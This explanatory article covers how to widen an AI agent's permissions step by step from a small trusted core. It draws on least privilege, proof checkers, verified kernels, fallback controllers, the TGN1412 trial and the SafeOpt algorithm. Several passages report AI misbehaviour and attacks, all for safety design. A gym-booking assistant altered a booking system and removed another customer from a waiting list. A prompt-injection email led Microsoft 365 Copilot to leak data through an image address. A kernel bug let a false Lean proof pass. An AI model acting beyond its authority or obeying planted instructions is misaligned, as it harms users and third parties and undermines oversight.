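# Expanding what an AI agent is trusted to do, step by step from a small verified start

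## What it means to grow a set of trusted actions

Anyone who puts an AI agent to work has to decide what it may do without asking first. A common approach is to start with a few actions there is good reason to think are safe, and to allow more as evidence comes in. Robotics researchers, companies that release software and developers of coding assistants all use versions of this approach, mostly under different names.

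An agent is a computer program that chooses its next step towards a goal and carries it out. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from four allied countries describe current agents as large language models joined to tools, outside data, memory and some way of planning. An action is one thing the model chooses to do and the tools carry out, such as opening a file, sending a message or moving money.

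### An office assistant

Suppose a small company installs an agent as an office assistant. At first it only reads files and answers questions about them. Some weeks later it also edits drafts, which a person then sends. Later it sends mail itself, and eventually it pays invoices.

The trusted set is the list of actions that the assistant may take without case-by-case approval, each with the conditions it applies under. In the first weeks the list has one entry: read files, in the shared folder. That entry, together with the reason for trusting it, is the starting core. The reason here is that reading cannot alter a file, and anyone can confirm it by looking at whether the assistant's login has write access. (Reading is not harmless in every way. An assistant that can open the payroll file can repeat a salary to the wrong colleague, so the payroll file had better be in some other folder.)

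Each addition to the list is an expansion step. Before taking one, a careful company sets a gate, a condition stated in advance that must be met first. The office manager might write down that the assistant may send mail once it has edited 200 drafts without changing a price, a name or a date. Those 200 drafts would be a clean record, meaning a run of observed actions with no failure of the kind that matters. A misplaced comma would not spoil the record, because the gate covers only prices, names and dates. The manager is the overseer, the person who judges whether the edits are acceptable. If she decides that 200 drafts are enough only after reading them, that condition is not a gate.

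A fallback is a simpler, better-understood behaviour that takes over when the agent leaves its trusted set. For example, when a message arrives in a language the assistant hasn't been tested on, the assistant saves a draft for a person instead of sending a reply. Revocation removes an action or a condition from the set. After the assistant sends one wrong attachment, the company might stop it from emailing outside addresses but still let it send internal mail.

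### What a step can widen

Each step can expand what an agent is trusted to do in three separate ways: it can allow new kinds of action, new operating conditions (the users, data, environment and software version around the agent) or higher stakes.

| Step | Kind of action | Operating conditions | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files to editing drafts | New | Same | Slightly higher; a person still reads each draft |
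| Editing drafts to sending mail | New | Same | Higher; nobody can reliably recall a sent message |
| Mail to colleagues, then to customers | Same | New recipients | Higher |
| Invoices under €200, then under €5,000 | Same | Same | Higher |

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to agents, treats drafting an email as reversible and sending it to an outsider as irreversible, even though the text may be identical. It calls for stricter controls on irreversible actions, which also include financial trades and database deletions.

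Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, reach a similar conclusion from computer security. They distinguish an agent's competence (what it can infer or plan) from its affordances (which actions its software makes possible) and its authority (which effects the surrounding system permits). Moving from drafting to sending, or from browsing to buying, changes the consequences of the next action even if the agent itself is identical. Two hundred good drafts are evidence of competence, but they are very little help in estimating what the company could lose if a message goes to the wrong address.

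Conditions can change without anyone deciding to change them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose tests assumed ordinary markets. In a severe disruption those tests no longer apply, even though nobody has changed the agent.

Some changes also widen the agent's permissions in one way and narrow them in another. The company might replace "any invoice under €200" with "invoices under €5,000 from suppliers we have used for a year". Zhang and Zhang's scheme would treat this as an expansion, because it always allows a pure reduction but requires any change that permits something new to meet an evidence condition.

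### Least privilege, and a ceiling

Security engineers were working on much of this decades before language models existed. Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and Levchenko (2017) was still teaching from them in a university lecture, *Principles*. One of these, the principle of least privilege, holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An accident then does less damage, and an investigator has fewer programs to audit.

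Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, everyone starts with no access, and the designer must justify each permission. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a faulty rule for granting access tends to lock out someone who then complains, while a faulty rule for forbidding access tends to let something through, which may never be noticed in normal use.

An agent should get a permission only if its job requires it, which is the principle of least privilege, and only if there is evidence that it can be trusted with it, which is what growing a trusted set adds. An agent whose job is reading files shouldn't get payment rights, even after a year of reading files without a mistake. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only at the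 start. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and then alters contracts and approves payments under the agent's trusted identity.

Zhang and Zhang build the two ideas into one rule. When the user first authorises the agent, the user also fixes a ceiling *B*, the full set of effects that the agent can ever have under that authorisation. Later the system may propose a new active set, *P*(proposed), on the strength of tests or a good record. A monitor that the agent cannot modify then grants only the overlap:

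*P* = *P*(proposed) ∩ *B*

If *B* includes payments up to €1,000, a person must issue a new authorisation before the assistant may pay €1,001, however many good payments it has already made. The rule is this strict because much of the evidence (test results, error rates, task histories) comes from the same session that would gain authority from it.

### Checking and extrapolation

The assistant receives a kind of invoice it has never paid before. The company could have two quite different reasons for letting the assistant pay it.

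One way is checking, in which a trusted part inspects each new item before anyone relies on it. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) explains why this works. Its first example is a program that decides whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that every link joins two different colours. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program also gives a witness, which is evidence that the answer is right. For "yes" the witness is the colouring. For "no" it is a closed loop with an odd number of links, because two colours cannot alternate all the way around such a loop. A second, much shorter program, the checker, then goes through the links to confirm the witness. The user is safe even if the first program is huge, obscure or wrong, because a wrong answer cannot have a valid witness.

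Only the checker has to be trusted, and it may be small enough for someone to prove correct. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted small protection mechanisms for a related reason. Ordinary use doesn't exercise the faulty paths, so someone has to read the code line by line, which is feasible only for a small system.

For the office assistant, the checker could be a short script that compares the supplier, bank account and amount on each invoice with those on an approved purchase order. The assistant proposes a payment, and the script releases the money if everything matches. But the script enforces only the rules written into it, so the specification has to be correct. If it doesn't require that the bill is still unpaid, the assistant can pay the same bill twice and pass the check both times.

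Mathematics shows how hard that is even under ideal conditions. In the proof language Lean, a small trusted program verifies every step of a proof, so a false step does not get through, but the program cannot check whether the formal statement being proved is what the mathematician meant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean from Google DeepMind and several universities, calls a statement with this error a "misformalization", and its maintainers have found and fixed 291 of them. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to put statistical learning theory into Lean, ranks a successful proof of the wrong statement as the most dangerous failure it encountered. Three wrongly stated goals survived several rounds of the AI's review of its own work, until a human constructed counterexamples. Sometimes the original question is itself ambiguous. In *Resolution of Erdős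 Problem #728* (2026), an AI system first proved one reading of a vaguely worded problem, and it was unclear whether Paul Erdős had meant that reading.

Most office work has no checker. Nobody can write a short script that tells a tactful email from a tactless one. So the company relies on extrapolation, using past behaviour in similar cases to predict the next case. This assumes that the next case really is similar, which has long been difficult to prove. David Hume, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, observed that reasoning from experience rests on the supposition "that the future will be conformable to the past". The entry explains that we can't defend this supposition by pointing out that it has usually held, because that argument assumes the very thing in dispute.

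Offices have to delegate work without first solving Hume's problem of induction, so in practice they need to ask in what respects a new task resembles past ones. Three hundred correct payments under €200 to familiar suppliers are good evidence that the next such payment will be correct. They are much weaker evidence about a €40,000 bill from a firm that first wrote this morning, although both tasks count as "paying an invoice". Even an accurate record can mislead. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They define reputation as an agent's public history and trust as a threshold that depends on the task, so an agent with a good reputation can still fall short of the threshold for a particular task.

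When a good specification exists, checking an agent's actions is a better basis for trust than its past performance. Tomašev and colleagues advise splitting a task until each piece can be checked, though pieces that each pass can still add up to a bad plan. Many systems combine checking with reliance on past performance. For instance, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has a mode in which automated classifiers approve actions in the user's place. The classifiers inspect the riskier actions, but they are themselves trained models, so the case for trusting them rests largely on their own past performance instead of the agent's.

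### Four settings

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its rule for choosing actions to collect more reward over time. To learn, it has to try new actions, and on a real drone or chemical plant some of those break the equipment. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to learn without such accidents. Safe exploration algorithms, one branch of this field, extrapolate from a few settings known to be safe to similar ones. They move to a neighbouring setting only when the measurements so far, combined with a mathematical assumption about how sharply results can change between neighbours, imply that it is also safe.

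In a staged release, a company gives a new product or model to a few users, watches what happens and then gives it to more. The software may be identical at every stage, but the range of operating conditions widens and the stakes grow with the number of people affected. The Australian guidance recommends the same approach for agents, with access and autonomy increasing in phases and continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or roll back. Its recommendations on progressive deployment don't specify what result would justify expansion. In its short announcement of the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate also tells organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks, which restricts how far the later phases can go.

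Agent permissions are the setting closest to the office assistant. A software agent works in a person's real files and accounts, and someone has to choose which actions need approval. If the agent asks about everything, people tire and approve actions without reading them. In this setting, the set of trusted actions often grows by habit. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users let the agent run for longer without approving each step, though they also interrupted it more often. They did not have to apply a set test before giving the agent more freedom. *Soei* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement for coding agents, with levels that run from suggesting code to unattended delivery, evidence requirements that rise with the level, and automatic demotion when the measurements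 worsen.

In the first three settings, the overseer can tell a good action from a bad one. In the fourth, the overseer may not be able to, because a system may write code with flaws too subtle for its overseer to find, or plan further ahead than its overseer can follow. Amplification and weak-to-strong training are two attempts to solve this problem. In amplification, a person judges hard work with the help of AI systems already trusted on easier work. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker one's judgements. In this setting, the overseer's ability to judge actions has to grow along with the agent's permissions.

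### Three questions

The same questions come up in each setting. The first is where the initial trust comes from, since the agent starts with no record. Trust in the office assistant's first actions depended on its login having no write access, and therefore on whoever configured that login. The second is which check or record justifies each step, and in what respect the cases it covers must be similar.

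The third question is when the steps have gone further than the evidence supports, and it arises even in everyday uses. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. The assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. This is overreach, an action beyond what the user or policy authorised, taken without an attacker's prompting. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not put the other customer back.

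## Choosing the starting core and the reason to trust it

The office assistant's starting core had one entry, reading files in the shared folder, and the reason to trust it was that its login had no write access. Developers can also base trust on a mathematical proof, a way to undo mistakes, long experience with an older system, or knowledge from another setting, such as a simulator or experiments on laboratory animals. Each of these reasons depends on assumptions, and failures usually happen because one of them is false.

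### A proof that nobody has to read

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long. In August 2026, dozens of agents running an Anthropic model wrote a version of the proof in Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. Nobody has to read all those lines to verify the proof, because Lean checks each step.

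Lean's kernel is the small trusted program that verifies each step of a proof. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare it to a verifier in cryptography, which has no reason to trust whoever supplies the proof. So a reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true has to trust the kernel and the theorem's formal statement, but not the agents that supplied the proof.

The formal statement of a theorem needs careful checking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well-formed, and only an attempted proof would fail. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is worse,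 because then the proof succeeds. For the real Fermat proof, a tool called comparator confirmed that the statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard reports that he also compiled the code and ran comparator himself.

The statement of Fermat's theorem is easy to check because it fits on one line. The classification of finite simple groups, which AI agents have also put into Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He also looked at the 290 OpenAI results released in October 2026 with Lean code attached. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

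A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written argument accompanying it is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written argument. This doesn't count against the formal theorem, but anyone who wants to build on the written argument still has to check it.

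### When the checker is wrong

How much else a reader has to trust depends on how the proof is checked. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a range of checks. In the weakest, two blue ticks in the editor mean that the kernel accepted the proof, provided that whoever wrote the imported libraries was honest. The strongest uses a tool called comparator. The reader writes the statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, because Lean files can run arbitrary commands while they compile. Comparator then exports the proof, replays it through the kernel where the submitted code can't interfere, and compares the proved statement with the reader's. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones.

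In July 2026 a false proof got past even this. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check certain parameters that disappear during an intermediate step. By hiding a malformed expression there, Kumar could get the kernel to accept a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. The proof also passed nanoda, a separately written checker, because the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug. The official note, *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), confirms that comparator gave no protection.

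Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, criticized the use of independent checkers in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed, and he compared using one to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later de Moura could partly answer him, because an OpenAI system had found several more kernel bugs and nanoda had caught them all.

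A second checker clearly helps against accidental errors, but it helps less against an opponent who is trying to fool both checkers. If each checker misses one bad proof in a thousand and their errors are independent, both will miss the same bad proof only once in a million. An opponent, however, searches specifically for proofs that both will miss. Such an opponent is still hypothetical among AI agents. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit Lean's bugs without being told to.

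Joachim Breitner's own remedy was con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under his supervision. It comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) acknowledges that this proof assumes set theory is consistent and was checked by the official Lean kernel. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because Löb's theorem limits how far any formal system can prove its own soundness.

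Anthropic had to run the agents, so it could not ignore their behavior as a reader of the proof can. A valid proof is no evidence about what else an agent did to the machine while writing it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,000 agents reproduced the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours. The agents' sandboxes had no internet access. A classifier vetted each command and file change before the software carried it out, and a monitor reviewed the agents' actions later.

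### How small a core can be

Con-leche's proof is about its source code, but a computer runs the output of a compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why this matters in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Suppose someone alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anybody who reads the compiler's source will notice, so the attacker also makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both changes from the source. The infected compiler still inserts them into every compiler that people build with it from the clean source. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

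An honest mistake in a compiler can also do damage. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which makes the compiler part of the core. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) derives the theorem in a few lines by exploiting a text-splitting function that gave one answer by Lean's logical definition and another when compiled. Lean can list what a proof depends on, and the list for this one showed its reliance on compiled code. Anthropic's proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

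One defence against Thompson's attack is diverse double-compiling, which David A. Wheeler worked out in the 2000s. An investigator compiles the suspect compiler's clean source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final program matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the suspect is clean, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same backdoor. Lean's developers have done something similar. Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to occur in both languages' tools to let a bad proof through both checkers.

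The other defence is to shrink the starting core. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a Linux-based operating system, announced that they could build their whole collection of more than 22,000 packages from a 357-byte program. The program turns pairs of typed characters into machine code and does little else, so a patient person can verify it by hand. The developers use it to make a slightly more capable tool, then a simple compiler, and after several more rounds the standard GNU compiler, with which they build everything else.

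It is a good example of growth from a tiny core, but the real core was larger than 357 bytes. The build also relied on an existing Linux kernel, an existing program of about 25 megabytes that directed it, and a processor that nobody had inspected. The later stages involve millions of lines of source code that people can read but mostly don't. A trap written openly in that source would survive the whole procedure.

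### Proofs about machines

An operating-system kernel, which is unrelated to a proof kernel, controls the hardware and decides which programs may use which parts of memory. If it is faulty, every permission that depends on it is doubtful. Klein (2009) reported a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a very small kernel, behaves as its specification requires, assuming that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler by verifying its output, as the research group Trustworthy Systems explains. The proof rules out classes of common errors in seL4, such as writing past the end of a reserved block of memory, so an agent, however clever, cannot exploit such errors to get from one compartment into another.

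People have kept finding faults in the parts outside the proofs. Release notes from seL4 (2026) describe a possible crash during cache maintenance on some older Arm processors, and Klein had listed cache management among the assumptions. According to the notes for another release, Anthropic reported several issues in seL4 code that the proofs do not cover. The guarantee applies only to single-core configurations, according to Heiser (2026). The proof of confidentiality also leaves out timing channels, in which one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take, as in the Spectre attacks of 2018.

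A verified component can also supervise an unverified one. Lui Sha described this idea, the Simplex architecture, in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). A complex controller that performs well but that nobody can verify normally runs the machine, with a simple, verified controller as the fallback. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe.

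Take a warehouse robot that is heading for a wall at its top speed of 2 metres per second. The fallback is to brake. If the brakes slow the robot by at least *b* = 1 metre per second every second, its stopping distance is

*v*² / 2*b* = 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres.

The decision module checks the distance to the wall ten times a second, and the robot covers at most 0.2 metres between checks, so the module must apply the brakes once the wall is less than 2.2 metres away. Even if the complex controller is a newly trained neural network, the robot will not hit the wall as long as the controller cannot interfere with the brakes or the decision module.

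If water spills on the floor and reduces *b* to 0.5, the robot needs 4 metres to stop and hits the wall at roughly 1.4 metres per second. The proof is still valid, but its assumption of a dry floor no longer holds.

Shielding brings the same approach to reinforcement learning. In "Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues start from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment can respond. An algorithm removes every state that breaks the rule, then repeatedly removes states from which the environment could force a breach whatever the agent did, until no such states remain. In each state that is left, the agent has at least one safe action. The shield either offers the agent only safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, and the agent can experiment within those limits. One of their examples is a hot-water tank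 that must neither overflow nor run dry. Even if the shield works correctly, the tank can overflow if the real pipe can deliver more water than the model allows for.

The rule can be wrong as well as the model. "Never hit the wall" doesn't cover the person walking behind the robot, or the pallet that slides off when the robot brakes. Some tasks also have no obvious fallback. An office agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both wrong.

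### Actions that seem harmless, or that someone can undo

Few companies can prove anything about their software agents, so most start with actions whose worst outcome looks tolerable. Reading a file doesn't change it, a sandbox keeps mistakes away from the real files, and version control lets programmers restore earlier versions of their work. Companies can trust a core like this without judging how good the agent is, which is largely why Claude Code runs many read-only commands without asking for permission.

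However, an assistant with read-only access can still leak data. Suppose the office assistant can read the payroll folder and open web pages. To open a page, its software sends an address to somebody else's computer, and that address can have almost any text on the end. If a document contains a hidden instruction to open a certain page with the director's salary added to the address, and the assistant obeys, the salary ends up in a stranger's server log. In June 2025 the company Aim Security described a real flaw of this type in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send a single email, and Copilot, while answering a later question from the recipient, could place internal data in the address of an image that loaded automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers.

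Military computing dealt with this problem in the 1970s. The model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed for the US Air Force bars a program from reading anything above its clearance and, if it handles secrets, from writing anywhere that people with a lower clearance can look. By that standard, whether reading is harmless depends on the agent's other permissions. An assistant that can only answer payroll staff can read payroll files fairly safely, and an assistant that has seen nothing private can use the open web fairly safely. An assistant with access to both could leak payroll data to the web, a danger that neither permission creates alone.

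Undoing a mistake depends on somebody noticing it before anyone acts on it. If the agent changes a price in a draft contract from €12,000 to €1,200, version control can restore the file in seconds, but that is little help if a colleague has already copied the lower figure into a message to the client. In many software teams, saving a change automatically publishes it, so editing a text file may change a live website. Restoring a file also requires saved copies that the agent cannot delete.

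A sandbox has to let something out, or the work inside it is useless. Each of the 1,000 agents that Martin describes was connected to a gateway, which passed the agent's requests to the model, a shared code store and a shared database. Anyone who trusts such a sandbox also trusts the gateway and the people who run whatever comes through it.

### What has worked before

Sha's article on Simplex gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Airlines had been flying with those laws for decades, so nobody had to prove them correct from first principles. Similarly, the algorithm SafeOpt starts from a "safe seed", which is often a setting that engineers have already run without trouble.

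A long record shows that something worked in its old surroundings. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, which had flown well. The software stored a number related to sideways speed in a space too small for large values. The number could never grow that large on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed much faster, so the number overflowed and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed the same way a moment earlier.

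A component's good record sometimes depends on other parts of the system without people realising it. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, reused software from an earlier model, the Therac-20, which had hardware interlocks that blocked dangerous doses. The designers of the Therac-25 left out many of those interlocks. Some of the software's faults had already been present in the Therac-20, and between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients.

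Human practice has the same weakness, since people do many things that nobody writes down. An accounts clerk may pay invoices by the official procedure and also ring the supplier whenever the supplier's bank account changes. An assistant that copies the official procedure will leave out the phone call.

### Knowledge from another setting: the TGN1412 trial

When nobody has done a task before, the initial trust has to rest on evidence from another setting. Robotics engineers train a controller in simulation and then put it on a real robot. A company buys an assistant because it did well on the vendor's test emails. Both the engineers and the company assume that the two settings match in the respects that matter. Drug developers make the same assumption with each new drug, and the best-known case of it failing was in London in 2006.

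TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, which direct much of the immune system, through a receptor called CD28. Its developer, the German company TeGenero, hoped to use it to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. Monkeys had tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. The standard conversion for body size gave an equivalent human dose of about 16 milligrams per kilogram, and a tenfold safety factor reduced this to 1.6. TeGenero chose 0.1, one five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose, which seemed very cautious by these calculations.

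On 13 March, at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, staff gave the drug to six healthy men and a placebo to two others, starting a new infusion about every ten minutes. The headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after each man's dose, so nearly all the men had received their infusions by the time the first man's reaction was clear. All six who got the drug developed a violent immune reaction, and within a day they were in intensive care with failing organs. They all survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

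The safety factors were based on the dose the monkeys tolerated, which was no guide to what humans would tolerate. Researchers at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control reported in 2010 that one type of T cell, the probable source of the reaction, carries CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys. The monkeys had therefore been safe from this reaction at any dose.

A calculation from the drug's own chemistry would have given a warning. The share of receptors that a drug occupies is roughly

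*C* / (*C* + *K*),

where *C* is its concentration and *K* is the concentration that fills half of them. For TGN1412, *K* was about 1.9 nanomoles per litre. The trial dose, 7 milligrams for a man of 70 kilograms, gives about 19 in 2.5 litres of blood plasma. So the very first dose would fill 19 / (19 + 1.9), or about 91%, of the receptors. A dose a hundred times smaller would fill about 9%.

After the trial, the British government appointed an expert group led by Gordon Duff. For drugs of this kind, the group recommended basing the first dose on an estimate of the smallest dose that should have any effect in humans, rather than on the largest dose that did animals no harm. It also recommended that staff dose one volunteer first and wait before dosing the next. The European Medicines Agency adopted both ideas in its 2007 guideline on first trials in humans.

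The waiting period is the more robust of the two because it can protect the second volunteer even when everybody has misunderstood the drug. It works only if the harm appears in time and someone acts on it. In a trial of a different drug in Rennes in January 2016, one man went to hospital after his fifth daily dose, and staff gave the other volunteers in his group another dose the next morning. The man who had gone to hospital died. The agency's revised 2017 guideline extended its advice to repeated and rising doses, including stopping rules written in advance.

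## Widening the set under a mathematical safety guarantee

Engineers who tune robots must decide how far to go beyond settings that have proved safe, much as doctors in a drug trial must decide how far to raise the dose after the first volunteers have tolerated it. Some engineers use safe exploration algorithms to make this decision, but the algorithms' safety guarantee fails if results can get worse faster than the engineers assumed.

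### A limit on steepness

Suppose a walker in thick fog stands 5 metres above a flood, on land that never drops by more than 10 centimetres per metre. She can walk 50 metres in any direction and keep her feet dry, even though she can't see the ground there. Mathematicians call such a limit on steepness a Lipschitz constant, *L*. A function *f* has Lipschitz constant *L* if any two inputs *x* and *x*′ satisfy

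|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *L* · *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *d* is the distance between them. For the walker *L* is 0.1, and 5 / 0.1 = 50.

The walker knows her height exactly, but a robot's measurements are noisy, so engineers also need to quantify their uncertainty. They often use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. The engineer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. After each measurement, the process gives a best guess *μ*(*x*) and a standard deviation *σ*(*x*) for every input, including inputs that nobody has tried. For example, with one popular kernel, a length scale of 1, a starting standard deviation of 1 and a single exact measurement, *σ* is about 0.1 at a distance of 0.1 from the measurement and about 0.8 at a distance of 1. At a distance of 2 it is 0.99, so the measurement hardly helps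 there.

### SafeOpt, one trial at a time

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) combines these two tools in an algorithm called SafeOpt. It looks for the setting with the best result without ever trying one whose result falls below a safety threshold *h*. The engineer supplies a finite list of settings, the threshold, a value for *L* and a safe seed (one or more settings already known to be safe). The algorithm then repeats four steps.

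1. For every setting *x*, it calculates a confidence interval *μ*(*x*) ± √*β* · *σ*(*x*), where a larger *β* makes the interval wider and the algorithm more cautious. It keeps only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals for *x*. The ends of that part are the lower bound *l*(*x*) and the upper bound *u*(*x*).
2. It adds a setting *x*′ to the trusted set if some *x* already in the set satisfies *l*(*x*) − *L* · *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*.
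3. It marks two groups inside the trusted set. Maximisers are settings that could still be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as every lower bound in the set. Expanders are settings that could enlarge the set: if the result at *x* were as good as *u*(*x*), step 2 would admit at least one new setting.
4. From the two groups together, it tries the setting with the widest interval and records the result.

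The seed is the starting core, and the inequality in step 2 is the gate. The engineer fixes the gate before the first trial, and the algorithm applies it after every measurement.

Suppose a robot has one dial, which starts at *x* = 0, with *h* = 0 and *L* = 1. After some trials at 0, the lower bound there is 0.5. The gate then admits every setting up to 0.5, because 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0. The algorithm tries 0.5 and gets a lower bound of 0.3, which admits every setting up to 0.8, even though the robot has never run above 0.5.

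SafeOpt needs the expanders because the settings that perform best can be different from the ones that help the trusted set grow. Sui and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that also stays inside the trusted set but always tries the setting with the highest upper bound. That method sometimes didn't try mediocre settings at the edge of the set, so the set stopped growing and never reached a better region beyond the edge.

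### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has several conditions. The function must respect *L*, every setting in the seed must be safe, and the noise must stay within known limits. The engineer must also know a number *B* that limits how irregular the function is by the kernel's standards, because the formula for *β* uses it. Under these conditions, two statements hold together with probability at least 1 − *δ*, where the engineer chooses *δ*:

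- every setting that the algorithm tries, at any time, is safe;
- after a finite number of trials, the algorithm can name a setting whose result is within *ε* of the best in the reachable region.

With *δ* = 0.01, at most one run in a hundred should include any unsafe trial. This is a much stronger guarantee than a 1% risk on each trial. The bound on the number of trials grows with the size of the reachable region, and halving *ε* for greater precision multiplies the bound by at least four.

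The reachable region starts as the seed. Each round adds every setting that the gate would admit if the engineer knew the results in the region so far to within *ε*, until there is nothing left to add. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm with the same precision and the same assumptions could certify any setting outside this region. If the dial is safe from 0 to 1, dangerous from 1 to 2 and excellent at 3, SafeOpt will never find the setting at 3, because each step must start from a safe setting and the dangerous stretch is too wide to step over.

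The theorem also doesn't protect an engineer who has chosen the wrong *L*. In the example with the dial, suppose that the true result at 0.5 is 0.4. The lower bound of 0.3 is then correct. But suppose that beyond 0.5 the result falls with a slope of −3. At 0.8 it is

0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.5,

which is well below the threshold, and the algorithm has admitted this setting to the trusted set. The earlier trials may have given no hint of trouble. If the result at 0 was 0.6, it had dropped by only 0.2 over half a unit, which is quite compatible with *L* = 1. With *L* = 3 the same trial at 0.5 would have admitted settings only up to 0.6, where the true result is 0.1. However, the algorithm would have needed many more trials to get as far as 0.5, since its first step would have reached only to 0.17.

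### Films, rats and a quadrotor

Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt on 100 artificial functions that fitted its assumptions, with 100 starting points for each. SafeOpt very rarely tried anything unsafe, while a standard algorithm with no safety rule often did.

They then used a public collection of film ratings by 943 people and counted a recommendation as unsafe if the viewer had rated the film below the overall average. One viewer had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars. SafeOpt started from that film and recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the viewer had rated above the average. The standard algorithm's fourth choice was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the viewer had rated below it.

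The medical test used recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries, covering 351 stimulations with 126 electrode patterns. Electrical stimulation of the spine can make leg muscles respond, but a badly chosen electrode pattern is often painful and can set back recovery. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable patterns with very few violations, while the standard algorithm soon chose an unsafe one. The test shows that the method suits the problem, but it used existing data, so no animal's treatment depended on it.

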